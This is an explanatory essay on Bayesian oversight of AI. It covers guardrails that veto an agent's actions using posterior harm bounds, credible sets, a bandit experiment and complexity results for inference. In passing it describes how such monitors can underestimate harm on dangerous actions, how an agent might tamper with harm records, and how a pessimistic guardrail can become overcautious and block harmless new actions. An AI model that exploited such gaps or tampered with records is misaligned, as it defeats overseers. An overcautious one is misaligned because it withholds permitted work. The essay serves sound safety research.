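# What the intractability of probabilistic inference means for Bayesian oversight of AI

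## What a Bayesian overseer is asked to do

Bayesian oversight is a proposed way to keep a capable AI system from doing harm. An overseer estimates the probability that each action proposed by another AI system will hurt somebody, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. The overseer bases its estimate on a large collection of rival accounts of how the world works. Each account has a probability, which the overseer revises using Bayes' rule as evidence arrives.

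Testing can show that a system behaved well in the cases tested. Advocates of Bayesian oversight hope for a stronger claim, that a dangerous action should trigger at least one alarm if the collection contains a correct account and the overseer heeds every account that the evidence leaves plausible. But the calculation this requires is enormous. For a rich enough collection, no computer can do it exactly, and complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no algorithm will do it in every case, even approximately. Whether the safety claim still holds depends on details, so it helps to begin with a case small enough to work by hand.

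### Three theories and one deletion

An AI agent runs a hospital's computers and asks to delete a folder of old files to free up disk space. The overseer has three theories about the folder. A *theory* here is any hypothesis that assigns probabilities to observations and to harm. It is also called a "world model" or "hypothesis" in much of the literature.

Under the duplicate theory, the hospital has another copy of the folder, so deleting this one harms nobody. Under the billing theory, a billing program occasionally reads the folder, and deleting it has a 2% chance of harming a patient by breaking that program. Under the only-copy theory, the folder holds the only record of some patients' allergies, and deleting it has a 60% chance of harming someone.

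Before seeing any evidence, the overseer gives each theory a *prior* probability. Then it looks at the access log, which shows that no program opened the folder in the past week. A quiet week is what one would expect of a duplicate. It would be rather surprising if the wards depended on the folder. The probability that a theory gives to the evidence is its *likelihood*. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood and rescales the products so that they add up to one. For a theory T and data D:

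$$P(T \mid D) = \frac{P(T)\,P(D \mid T)}{\sum_{T'} P(T')\,P(D \mid T')}$$

The result is the *posterior*, the probabilities of the theories after the update.

| Theory | Prior | Likelihood of a quiet week | Product | Posterior | Probability of harm if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Billing | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Only copy | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

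The products sum to 0.5, so the rescaling just doubles them.

A *guardrail* is a check that rejects an action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. Suppose the hospital sets the threshold at 5%. The obvious estimate is the average over theories, weighted by the posterior: 0.80 × 0 + 0.15 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.033. That is under 5%, so the deletion goes ahead. A more cautious guardrail uses the *credible set*, the theories whose posterior probability is at least, say, 1%, and blocks an action if any of them puts the probability of harm above the threshold. The only-copy theory is in this set and puts that probability at 60%, so this guardrail blocks the deletion. A system that kept only the best-fitting theory would estimate the probability of harm as zero and delete the folder.

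Suppose the overseer waits through a second quiet week. The same arithmetic now gives 0.928, 0.065 and 0.007. The only-copy theory has dropped out of the credible set, and both guardrails allow the deletion. The deletion could still be a disaster, but if the only-copy theory were true, two quiet weeks in a row would happen only one time in a hundred. Safety claims for Bayesian overseers generally rest on this idea that evidence can mislead but seldom misleads badly. Mathematicians can make "seldom" precise and derive a *harm bound*, an upper limit on the true probability of harm that the overseer can compute without knowing which theory is true.

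All this assumes that the *true theory*, the one that generates the observations, is on the list with a prior above zero. Statisticians call this assumption *realizability*. If the folder's real role is not on the list, the table does not help.

### Where the proposals come from

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, illustrated the idea in his December 2023 keynote, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment* (Bengio, 2023), with a robot facing two doors. Two theories fit everything the robot has seen. Under the first, people die if it goes left and it gets cake if it goes right. Under the second, there is cake on the left and nothing much on the right. A robot that settles on one theory at random picks the second half the time, and that theory is wrong half the time, so people die with probability 25%. A robot that considers both theories goes right, and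 nobody dies. Bengio noted that this is easy with two theories, and the research question is what to do with an exponential number of them.

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), Bengio proposed representing theories as computer programs of any length, so that the collection would include any correct explanation a human could conceive. The prior favours short programs by giving a theory L bits long a weight proportional to 2<sup>−L</sup>. (The priors in the hospital example follow this rule if the duplicate theory is one bit shorter than its rivals.) The safety rule is the veto, under which the AI does not take an action if any plausible theory predicts that it would cause major harm. The true theory should be among the plausible ones, so an action is safe if the search finds no plausible theory that predicts major harm from it.

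In symbols, the plan is to look for a theory H for which P(H, harm | a, c, D) exceeds a threshold, where a is the action, c the context and D the data. This score is the theory's posterior probability times the probability of harm it predicts, so the only-copy theory scores 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03 after the first week. The scores of all the theories add up to the average probability of harm. A thousand theories scoring 0.0005 each would therefore all fall below a threshold of 0.001, even though the total probability of harm was one half. So either the threshold has to shrink as the number of theories grows, or the overseer has to add up the scores. The keynote raised the opposite worry, that averaging can hide the danger if the true theory is almost the only one that predicts it.

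Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), a large group that included Bengio, named and defined the wider family of such proposals in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce. The *world model* describes how the system's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, with a proof, a bound on a probability, or something comparable. The definition adds that the specification should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation, and that the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible.

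Much work of this kind uses a single hand-built world model, as engineers do for aircraft controllers. But the definition explicitly allows a set of world models or a probability distribution over them, and likewise for specifications. A Bayesian overseer uses a distribution, with the posterior serving as the world model and the guardrail doing the checking.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest description of a Bayesian overseer, which it calls *Scientist AI*. The system is meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, both as a guardrail for other AI systems and as an aid to scientific research, including research on how to build safer AI. It has two parts. A world model generates theories in proportion to their posterior probability, and an "inference machine" returns the probability that a possible answer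 to a question is right, averaged over the theories. As a guardrail, the Scientist AI would gather the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimate the probability that a proposed action violates at least one of them, and reject the action if the estimate is above a threshold. In the short term, the plan is to fine-tune existing language models to produce explanations of risk. The stronger safety claims apply to a later system that developers would train from scratch to match the posterior.

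Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build a Bayesian overseer, with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the group's current formal safety argument, still treats the Bayesian posterior as the target that training should approach. The other main branch of this work has moved away from overseers. Dalrymple had been running Safeguarded AI, a British government programme that originally aimed to have powerful AI deployed only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". By May 2026, according to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and verification, initially for cybersecurity, partly because timely international agreement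 on gatekeepers looked less likely.

### Why not keep one good theory?

Keeping one theory would take far less computation, and ordinary machine learning does roughly that by searching for a single network that fits the data well. Bengio and colleagues object that when several explanations fit equally well, the usual training objective does not reward spreading belief among them. A learner that puts all its belief on one explanation scores just as well, but it will be confident about questions the data did not settle, which may include whether an action kills people.

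More data doesn't always solve this. Bengio points to a result from the theory of causation showing that several causal theories can fit even infinite data from passive observation. Suppose a nightly backup and a slow network always occur together. The backup may slow the network, or the slow network may trigger the backup. Both theories fit the logs, however long the logs get, but they predict different outcomes if somebody cancels the backup. An overseer has to judge that sort of intervention.

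The meaning of "harm" is uncertain too. A safety rule in ordinary language has many readings, and an agent under pressure to finish a task may find one that permits its action. An overseer that weighs all the plausible readings can reject an action that violates the rule under only some of them.

These are good reasons, at least if confident error is the greatest danger, but acting on each one makes the collection of theories bigger. A theory that has to answer 100 separate yes-or-no questions about the world is one of 2<sup>100</sup> possible theories, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, and the denominator of Bayes' rule has a term for every one.

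### What "intractable" means

Computer scientists judge the cost of a problem by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. If it grows like n<sup>3</sup>, or n to any other fixed power, the cost is *polynomial*. If it grows like 2<sup>n</sup>, the cost is *exponential*. At n = 100 the polynomial n<sup>3</sup> comes to a million steps, which is nothing. A machine doing a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years for 2<sup>100</sup>. By convention a problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time. (The convention is crude. An n<sup>50</sup> algorithm is useless, and some exponential algorithms do fine on the inputs people actually have.)

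A short theory can still be hard to compute with. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Go, whose nine rules fit on a page of code, though perfect play is computationally out of reach. Everyday inference can be hard for the same reason. It's easy to say how likely the grass is to be wet if it has rained. But to work out how likely it is to have rained given that the grass is wet, one has to consider every combination of the other things that could have wetted it, such as snow and sprinklers, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

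Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" comes with evidence that anyone can verify in polynomial time. A typical member: given a list of constraints on n yes-or-no questions, is there a set of answers that satisfies them all? There may be 2<sup>n</sup> sets to try, but checking any one of them is quick. The search for a single dangerous theory looks much like this. Once somebody has found one, the overseer can usually check its prior, its fit to the data and its verdict on the action. (Its posterior probability is another matter, because of that denominator.)

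Other problems require counting solutions, and these make up the class *#P*, pronounced "sharp P". Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, since anyone who knows the number of solutions knows whether it is zero. Theorists believe counting is much harder. Averaging harm over all theories amounts to a counting problem.

We can prove a statement like that with a *reduction*, a quick recipe that turns every instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that an answer to the new instance yields an answer to the old one. Suppose we have any list of constraints on n yes-or-no questions. We decide each answer by tossing a fair coin, and stipulate that harm occurs exactly when the answers satisfy every constraint. The probability of harm is then the number of satisfying sets of answers divided by 2<sup>n</sup>. For example, three questions have eight possible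 sets of answers, and if four of them satisfy the constraints, the probability is one half. Anyone who could compute this probability exactly for every list of constraints could multiply it by 2<sup>n</sup> to get the count, so computing a probability of harm is at least as hard as counting satisfying sets.

The reduction establishes only *worst-case hardness*, meaning that no efficient algorithm handles every instance, including contrived ones. It does not show whether a particular hospital's folder is a hard instance.

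Hardness results also rest on an assumption, usually that NP contains problems with no polynomial algorithm. Most researchers believe this, but nobody has proved it. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, reported on 25 November that the question, posed in 1971, was still open and that a fleet of AI agents was working on it in public. A related algebraic question had been settled two days earlier. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, recounts that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that no polynomial-size circuit built only from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent. This matters here because the permanent is a counting quantity. For a table of zeros and ones showing which of n workers can do which of n jobs, it counts the ways to give every worker a different job. The proofs therefore rule out one kind of shortcut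 for counting without relying on an unproved assumption. But computers can do more than add and multiply, so the hardness results for Bayesian inference still depend on one.

### Exact answers and two kinds of near miss

*Exact inference* means computing a posterior probability precisely. An overseer could probably manage with an approximation. A *relative approximation* is within a fixed factor of the true probability, while an *additive approximation* is within a fixed distance of it.

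Suppose an action's true posterior probability of harm is 0.0001 and the guardrail's threshold is 0.001. A relative approximation within a factor of two returns a value between 0.00005 and 0.0002, so the guardrail correctly allows the action. An additive approximation within 0.01 can return anything from 0 to 0.0101. It can also return 0 for an action whose probability of harm is 0.01, ten times the threshold. Additive approximation is therefore nearly useless for rare catastrophes unless its error bound is very small. It works better for common events. If the true probability is 0.4, an estimate within 0.01 is excellent, while one within a factor of two is poor.

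Additive approximation is attractive because it can be done by sampling. If an overseer could draw theories at random from the posterior, 10,000 draws would normally be enough to estimate the average probability of harm to within about 0.01, however many theories there were. Drawing from the prior is often easy, but drawing from the posterior is harder. The simplest method is to draw a theory from the prior, use it to simulate data, and discard the theory unless the simulated data match the real data. If the real data had a one-in-a-million chance under the prior, this takes about a million tries for each theory kept, and any sizeable dataset is far less probable than that. Bengio named sampling and summing over theories as the two hard problems of probabilistic inference and called both intractable.

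Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that exact Bayesian induction is typically intractable and hope to use approximations instead. Bengio and colleagues want to train a neural network to answer the overseer's questions quickly, and they claim hard guarantees only in the limit as computing power grows. But a deployed overseer has a fixed amount of computing power and has to rule on the next action now. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and place inference that converges to the right answer if it runs forever at level 6. They consider guarantees strong only from level 8, where one can also say after a finite time how much remains unchecked.

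## Write out what a harm bound needs computed

A hardness result applies to a particular quantity, so anyone judging a proposal must first write down the quantities its safety claim depends on. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) is a good example because it states its harm bounds as formulas and proves them.

The argument starts with a committee whose members hold rival theories that fit the data equally well, one of which is correct. If the committee adopts the highest estimate of harm from any member, its estimate can't be lower than the correct member's. In practice the data support some theories better than others, and the mathematics is mostly about how little support a theory can have before the committee can safely ignore it.

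### What the proofs assume

The collection of theories has to be countable, meaning one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, possibly forever. Any collection of computer programs qualifies, because one can number all programs this way. A family of theories with a continuously adjustable parameter does not qualify, because a smooth prior gives each exact setting a probability of zero.

The proofs also assume realizability, and without it the posterior may not converge. Suppose a coin is fair, but an overseer has only two theories about it, that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. Bengio and colleagues show that the posterior swings between the two theories forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each.

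Harm is a yes-or-no variable, and every theory assigns it a probability for each action in each context. Developers don't have to write down a safety rule, because the theories can represent disagreements about what counts as harm. But the theories need data that carry information about harm, and the paper leaves the problem of generating those data to future work.

### A bound for independent data

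In the easiest case, the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, like repeated rolls of the same die. If the theories all make different predictions, a 1949 theorem by Joseph Doob implies that the posterior probability of the true theory tends to one. So from some point on, the true theory has a higher posterior than any rival.

Proposition 3.3 of the paper turns this into a harm bound. The overseer gives each theory the score from Bengio's earlier essay, its posterior times the probability of harm it predicts. It finds the theory with the highest score and uses that theory's probability of harm as the bound. Write T* for the true theory, T′ for the one with the highest score, and h(T) for the probability of harm under T. Since T′ has the highest score,

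$$P(T' \mid D)\,h(T') \;\ge\; P(T^* \mid D)\,h(T^*).$$

Once the true theory has the highest posterior, replacing P(T′ | D) on the left with P(T* | D) cannot make the left side smaller. Dividing both sides by P(T* | D) then gives the bound, h(T′) ≥ h(T*).

The proposition's weakness is that it holds only "from some point on". It does not specify when that point comes, so a disaster in the first week would not contradict it. The overseer also cannot tell from the data whether the point has passed.

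### How far the true theory can fall

An overseer's observations are not independent, because an agent's actions affect what later logs contain. The posterior probability of the true theory therefore need not approach one. For example, if two theories disagree only about the first week, later evidence cannot distinguish them. But we can still bound how far the true theory's posterior probability can fall.

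The argument tracks W, which is one divided by the posterior of the true theory. W is large when the evidence has misled the overseer. Suppose that in the hospital example the folder is the only copy. That theory's prior is 0.25, so W starts at 4. With probability 0.1, no program opens the folder in the first week, the posterior drops to 0.05, and W rises to 20. With probability 0.9, some program opens it. The three theories give that event probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, so the posterior of the only-copy theory rises to 0.45 and W falls to 2.22. The average of W after one week is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2.22 = 4, the same as its starting value.

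This is no accident of the numbers. When an observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the posterior of T* by P(z | T*) / P(z), where P(z) is the prediction averaged over all the theories. It therefore multiplies W by the inverse of that fraction. Averaging over the possible observations, using the true theory's probabilities because that theory generates them, gives

$$\sum_z P(z \mid T^*)\; W\,\frac{P(z)}{P(z \mid T^*)} \;=\; W \sum_z P(z) \;\le\; W.$$

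The true probabilities cancel, leaving a sum of probabilities that is at most one. The sum can be less than one because it covers only observations that the true theory allows. All the probabilities can depend on everything that happened before, so the data don't have to be independent.

A *supermartingale* is a quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) explain in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* that every supermartingale that never goes negative corresponds to the wealth of a gambler in some game where no bet has a positive expected profit. Jean Ville proved in a 1939 thesis that such a gambler, risking only the starting stake, has a probability of at most 1/c of ever multiplying it by c (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2009, *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values*). For example, the chance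 of *ever* doubling your money in a run of fair bets is at most one half (*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests*, 2025).

Proposition 4.2 applies this to W. If the posterior of the true theory falls to a fraction δ of its prior, W has grown by a factor of 1/δ, and the probability that this ever happens is at most δ. In the hospital, the posterior of the only-copy theory fell from 0.25 to about 0.007, or 3% of its prior, after two quiet weeks. If that theory is true, the probability that its posterior ever falls that low is at most about 3%.

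Nobody can improve this limit without adding assumptions. Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which a single rival theory predicts a particular first observation with certainty, while the true theory gives it probability δ. Both theories treat everything afterwards as fair coin tosses, so later observations don't change the theories' probabilities. With probability δ, the first observation turns up, and the true theory's posterior probability falls to roughly δ times its prior (if the prior was small) and stays there.

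### Two bounds that hold from the first observation

Let δ now be the chance of failure that the hospital will accept over the overseer's whole lifetime. Proposition 4.3, which the authors call the weak bound, holds for every action at every time with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$h(T^*) \;\le\; \max_T \frac{P(T \mid D)\,h(T)}{\delta\,P(T^*)}$$

This is because the true theory has an entry on the list. By Proposition 4.2, its posterior is at least δP(T*), so the factor multiplying h(T*) in that entry is at least one. The largest entry is therefore at least h(T*).

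The denominator contains the prior of the true theory, which nobody knows. The developers must pick a number they are confident the prior exceeds. If they pick 0.01 and accept a 5% chance of failure, the bound divides every score by 0.0005, which multiplies it by 2,000. For an action to pass a 5% threshold, no theory may then score above 0.000025. Bengio and colleagues warn that the factor can push the bound far above 1, where it carries no information.

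Their stronger result uses a credible set, an idea they take from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which applies it to a system that learns to copy a human demonstrator. To build the set, they rank the theories by posterior probability and choose a cutoff α between 0 and 1. A theory belongs to the set if its posterior is at least α times the sum of its own posterior and the posteriors of all the theories ranked above it.

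Proposition 4.4 states that if α is below δP(T*), the true theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof uses the work on W, which shows that with that probability the true theory's posterior never drops below δP(T*), so it is always above α. The combined posterior in the definition is never more than one, so the true theory passes the test. Proposition 4.5 follows because, when the true theory is in the set, the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set predicts is at least as high as the true one.

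The table below applies this to the hospital folder over four quiet weeks. It assumes a 5% chance of failure and a prior of 0.25 for the true theory, so α must be below 0.0125. I use 0.012.

| Quiet weeks so far | Average over theories | Independent-data bound | Weak bound | Credible-set bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 60% | over 100% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 60% | 35% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 60% | 4.6% | 2% |
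| 4 | 0.03% | 2% | 1.6% | 0% |

With a threshold of 5%, the average permits the deletion after one week, the credible-set bound after two, the weak bound after three and the independent-data bound after four. The independent-data bound is slowest because the duplicate theory predicts no harm, so its score is always zero and the highest score has to belong to one of the other theories, however improbable they have become. Without the billing theory on the list, this bound would stay at 60% forever.

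If the folder is the only copy and the quiet weeks were bad luck, the credible-set bound is wrong from the second week on. The 5% chance of failure includes this case. That 5% applies to the whole time the overseer runs rather than to each decision, which is attractive in a safety claim.

Cohen and colleagues call the choice of α one of the main weaknesses of their results, because a good choice requires an estimate of the true theory's prior, and they say they have no general guidance to offer. In their 2026 safety argument, Bengio and colleagues measure safety against the posterior instead of the true theory, so they don't need this estimate.

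### How many theories the guardrail may have to consult

The cutoff also controls how large the credible set can get. Take the theories in the set one at a time, from the most probable down. Each new one contributes at least a fraction α of the running total including itself, so each step multiplies the total by at least 1/(1 − α). The total starts at the posterior of the top theory and cannot exceed one. If N is the number of theories in the set, then

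$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)^{N-1} P(T_{\text{top}} \mid D) \;\le\; 1.$$

Suppose again that the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and the developers accept a 5% chance of failure, so α must be just below 0.0005. If the top theory has a posterior of 0.1, the inequality allows about 4,600 theories. A computer could check that many before each action, at least if each check takes little compute.

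But a prior of 0.01 is high for a theory of anything complicated. Under a prior that favours short programs, a theory that takes 100 bits to describe (about a dozen characters of text) has a prior of about 2<sup>−100</sup>. The cutoff is then about 4 × 10<sup>−32</sup>, and the inequality allows about 6 × 10<sup>31</sup> theories.

These are upper limits, and the set may be far smaller. If the evidence has pushed the top theory's posterior up to 0.999, the limit is three theories in the first case, though still about 2.5 × 10<sup>28</sup> in the 100-bit case. The limit also depends on how one defines the set. The proof of Proposition 4.4 only requires the true theory's posterior to be above α, so a guardrail could use just the theories with a posterior of at least α and keep the same guarantee. There can be at most 1/α of those, which is about 2,000 in the first case and 2.5 × 10<sup>31</sup>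 in the second.

Cohen and colleagues suggest reducing the dependence on the prior by starting the guarantee after some observations and treating the posterior at that point as the new prior. If each observation refutes half of the remaining probability, the true theory's share doubles every time, and about 94 observations raise it from 2<sup>−100</sup> to above 0.01. The method works badly when the rival theories agree with the true one nearly all the time and each goes wrong on a different day, because they are then eliminated one by one and the true theory's share rises slowly.

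### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tried the guardrails on a small *bandit* problem, a row of ten slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. Each arm has some of ten possible features. The agent can see each arm's features but doesn't know which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of paying features it has, and actual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of one. A theory is a guess about which features pay, so there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 theories, all with the same prior.

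If a reward exceeds a certain level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The level is set at roughly the average reward expected from the best arm, so the high-paying arms are also the dangerous ones. The agent favours arms that it expects to pay well, and a guardrail vetoes those it rates too dangerous. An episode also ends after 25 steps, or if the guardrail vetoes all ten arms. The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, at several veto thresholds. One averages harm over the posterior, one uses the independent-data bound, and one uses the credible-set bound. The fourth has an unfair advantage because it uses the true theory.

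At low thresholds the cheating guardrail allows almost no explosions. At a threshold of 10% it allows many, because 25 steps with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of an explosion. Even a perfect harm bound limits only the risk of a single action, so whoever sets the threshold has to account for the number of actions. The averaging guardrail also prevents explosions at low thresholds and allows many at higher ones, and it generally earns less than the cheating one.

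The credible-set guardrail's behaviour depends heavily on α. With α near 1, the set shrinks towards the single most probable theory and the guardrail rejects few actions. The agent earns more reward for a while, but explosions are common. With α near 0, the guardrail rejects almost every action, even at the higher thresholds, so explosions and rewards are both rare. In between, it does about as well as plain averaging, sometimes with slightly more explosions and slightly less reward. The independent-data guardrail, whose assumptions the experiment violates, behaves like the credible-set guardrail at low α.

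The paper also reports how often the bound was in fact an overestimate. The proved guarantee is weak here because each theory has a prior of 1/1,024. Limiting the chance of failure to 5% requires α below about 0.00005, and above about 0.001 the guarantee disappears. For larger values of α, the bound held much more often than guaranteed, but this good overall rate came from the safer actions. For dangerous actions, with a true harm probability of one half, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. An overseer's good average record can therefore hide failures on dangerous actions.

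The experiment does not test how hard the bound is to compute, and was not meant to. It has only 1,024 theories, so a program can list them all and compute the posterior exactly. The harm probability under each theory is just the area under one tail of a bell curve. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, describes these as toy settings in which exact calculation is possible. With a hundred features instead of ten, no program could list all the theories.

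### Overcaution

The extreme caution at low α also occurs outside bandits, because adding theories to the credible set can raise the highest estimate of harm but never lower it. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems, noting that some simple theories may predict harm from harmless actions and still fit any amount of data.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, show where such theories come from. Their agent plans for the worst case among the theories making up, say, 95% of its posterior. The safety proof uses an altered copy of the true theory, which agrees with the original until a particular event happens and predicts no reward from then on. Until the event happens, both theories predict the same observations, so the ratio between their posteriors never changes. A sufficiently pessimistic agent includes the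 copy among the theories it plans for, and so avoids being the one to cause the event for the first time. The proof covers even catastrophes that nobody thought to specify, but it applies equally to harmless novelties, so the agent avoids causing those too.

This could be a serious problem for a guardrail. As a rough calculation, suppose the true theory takes 100 bits to write and the evidence has raised its posterior almost to one. A copy with an extra clause saying that installing the new printer driver will kill someone has a posterior of about 2<sup>−k</sup> if the clause adds k bits. With the cutoff at 4 × 10<sup>−32</sup>, the copy belongs in the credible set for any k up to 104. The guardrail would then block any new kind of action if a clause predicting disaster from it could be written in 104 bits, and observation alone would not help. Raising α removes these copies from the credible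 set but also gives up the guarantee.

Pessimism is useful when the records are unreliable. Bengio and colleagues compare the theory that a variable tracks harm with the theory that it tracks *recorded* harm. The two theories agree as long as the recording works, so the data will not favour the right one. If an agent tampers with the records, the data will support the wrong one. With a small enough α, the credible set very probably contains both theories until the recording first fails. If the right theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can reject tampering before any has occurred.

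The usual remedy for overcaution is a mentor, which is a human or a trusted policy that can act when the system will not. If the mentor installs the driver and nobody dies, the printer theory is refuted. Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of asking for help falls towards zero. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves a stronger performance result for a related Bayesian agent, whose total shortfall against the best mentor grows more slowly than time. It also proves that the agent, when acting on its own, will not trigger any given simple event until a mentor has done so. It leaves computable approximations to future work. Bengio and colleagues also suggest a mentor for their guardrail, but they have not proved any limit on how much the guardrail would overestimate harm.

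Some evidence suggests that a tiny cutoff can work. Cohen and colleagues simulated an assistant that learned to choose restaurants for a travel agency's fussy clients. It had about half a million theories of how the human expert chose, and α was 10<sup>−14</sup>. Over 20 runs, it asked the expert for help in about 1.5% of time steps on average, and no client ever left. But the theories were all of one simple form, and ordinary experience was enough to distinguish any two. A collection of all programs would also contain the doctored copies.

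### The separate computations

A guardrail that uses the credible-set bound has to do four things before each ruling:

1. Compute the *weight* of a given theory, which is its prior times the probability it assigns to all the data so far.
2. Find all the theories whose weight is high enough for the credible set.
3. Compute the probability of harm that each of those theories assigns to the proposed action. When harm depends only on the next state of the world, this is a sum over the possible next states.
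4. Take the maximum of those probabilities, or at least establish whether it exceeds the threshold.

To get a theory's posterior from its weight, one has to divide by the *normalising constant*, the denominator of Bayes' rule, which is the sum of the weights of all the theories. This constant is the same for every theory, so it cancels when one compares two of them. As Shafer and colleagues note, the ratio of two posteriors is the ratio of the priors times the ratio of the likelihoods. The constant also cancels in the test for membership of the credible set, because it is the denominator on both sides, so the guardrail needs only the weights of the theory in question and of those ranked above it. The independent-data bound doesn't need the constant either, but the weak bound, the plain average and the simpler set of theories with a posterior of at least α all do.

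The credible-set guardrail avoids the enormous sum, but it has to search the set instead, which may well be harder. Finding one theory in the set that predicts too much harm is enough to block an action, but allowing an action requires showing that the set contains no such theory, even among those not yet examined. The maximum over the theories found so far may not be a harm bound, because it could be below the true probability of harm.

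Bengio lists estimating the posterior and searching for a cautious theory as separate open problems, and hopes that trained networks will help with both. In the paper, he and his colleagues write that approximating the credible set, whether with a trained network or by random sampling, is "much more difficult than approximating the posterior alone". For sampling, this is true even if the overseer can draw theories at random from the exact posterior. It could then easily estimate the average probability of harm. But a theory that barely enters the credible set at a cutoff of 0.0005 would turn up on average once in 2,000 draws, and the overseer would need about 6,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At the cutoff for a 100-bit theory, it would need about 8 × 10<sup>31</sup> draws.

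## Match each quantity to the known hardness results

Most published hardness results for probabilistic inference concern Bayesian networks. They still apply to a guardrail that doesn't explicitly use a Bayesian network if its collection of theories can express the networks used in the proofs.

### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network*, or belief network, is a compact way to write down probabilities for many variables at once. Each variable is a node. Arrows run into it from its *parents*, the variables it directly depends on, and the arrows never form a loop. Each node has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. To get the probability of a complete setting of all the variables, one multiplies together one entry from each table:

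$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

*Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2011) uses a medical example with seven variables, including cancer, a brain tumour, headaches and the result of a scan. A patient has a 20% chance of cancer. The chance of a tumour is 20% with cancer and 5% without it. A table of every combination of the seven variables would need 191 separate numbers, while the network needs 18.

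The saving in storage doesn't necessarily make questions easy to answer. Finding the overall chance of a tumour, for example, means adding up the cases with and without cancer: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.08. In general, answering a question about one variable requires a sum over every combination of values of the variables that are neither asked about nor observed.

An overseer's problem can be written as a network like this. Some nodes represent which theory is true, others represent the hidden state of the world and the logs, and a final node represents whether the action does harm. A collection containing all computer programs includes every such network. To avoid a hardness result, a designer has to exclude the networks its proof relies on.

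### Cooper's reduction

Gregory Cooper, then a medical informatics researcher at Stanford, proved that computing probabilities in Bayesian networks is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. The published version dates from 1990. The proof is a reduction from 3-satisfiability, or 3SAT, as Chavez and Cooper (1989), in *An Empirical Evaluation of a Randomized Algorithm for Probabilistic Inference*, note. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives of which at least one must hold. The question is whether any setting of the variables satisfies every clause. Take this formula:

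$$(a \lor b \lor c) \;\land\; (\lnot a \lor \lnot b \lor c) \;\land\; (a \lor \lnot b \lor \lnot c)$$

The symbol ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The reduction turns the formula into a network in three steps:

1. Make a node for each of a, b and c. These have no parents, and each is true with probability one half, like a fair coin.
2. Make a node for each clause, with its three variables as parents. Its table contains only zeros and ones, so the node is true exactly when the clause holds.
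3. Make one last node, V, with the clause nodes as parents. It is true exactly when they all are.

Each clause fails for just one of the eight settings of the coins. The first fails when all three variables are false, the second when a and b are true and c is false, and the third when a is false and b and c are true. The other five settings satisfy the formula, so V is true with probability 5/8. If we added the other five possible clauses on these three variables, each would rule out one more setting and the probability would be zero.

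In general, the probability that V is true is above zero exactly when the formula has a solution. Anyone who could compute probabilities in every network quickly could therefore solve every 3SAT problem quickly. (There is a catch in the third step. With m clauses as parents, V needs a table of 2<sup>m</sup> rows, and building that would itself take exponential time. A chain of nodes fixes this. Each link has two parents, the previous link and the next clause, and is true when both of them are.)

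The construction uses no evidence and only one theory, so computing the exact probability of harm could be intractable even for a guardrail that was given the true theory.

### From solving to counting

The exact probability of V also gives the number of solutions, as in the earlier coin-toss reduction. According to Park and Darwiche's *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (2011), Dan Roth proved in 1996 that computing an exact probability in a Bayesian network is *#P-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any counting problem in #P.

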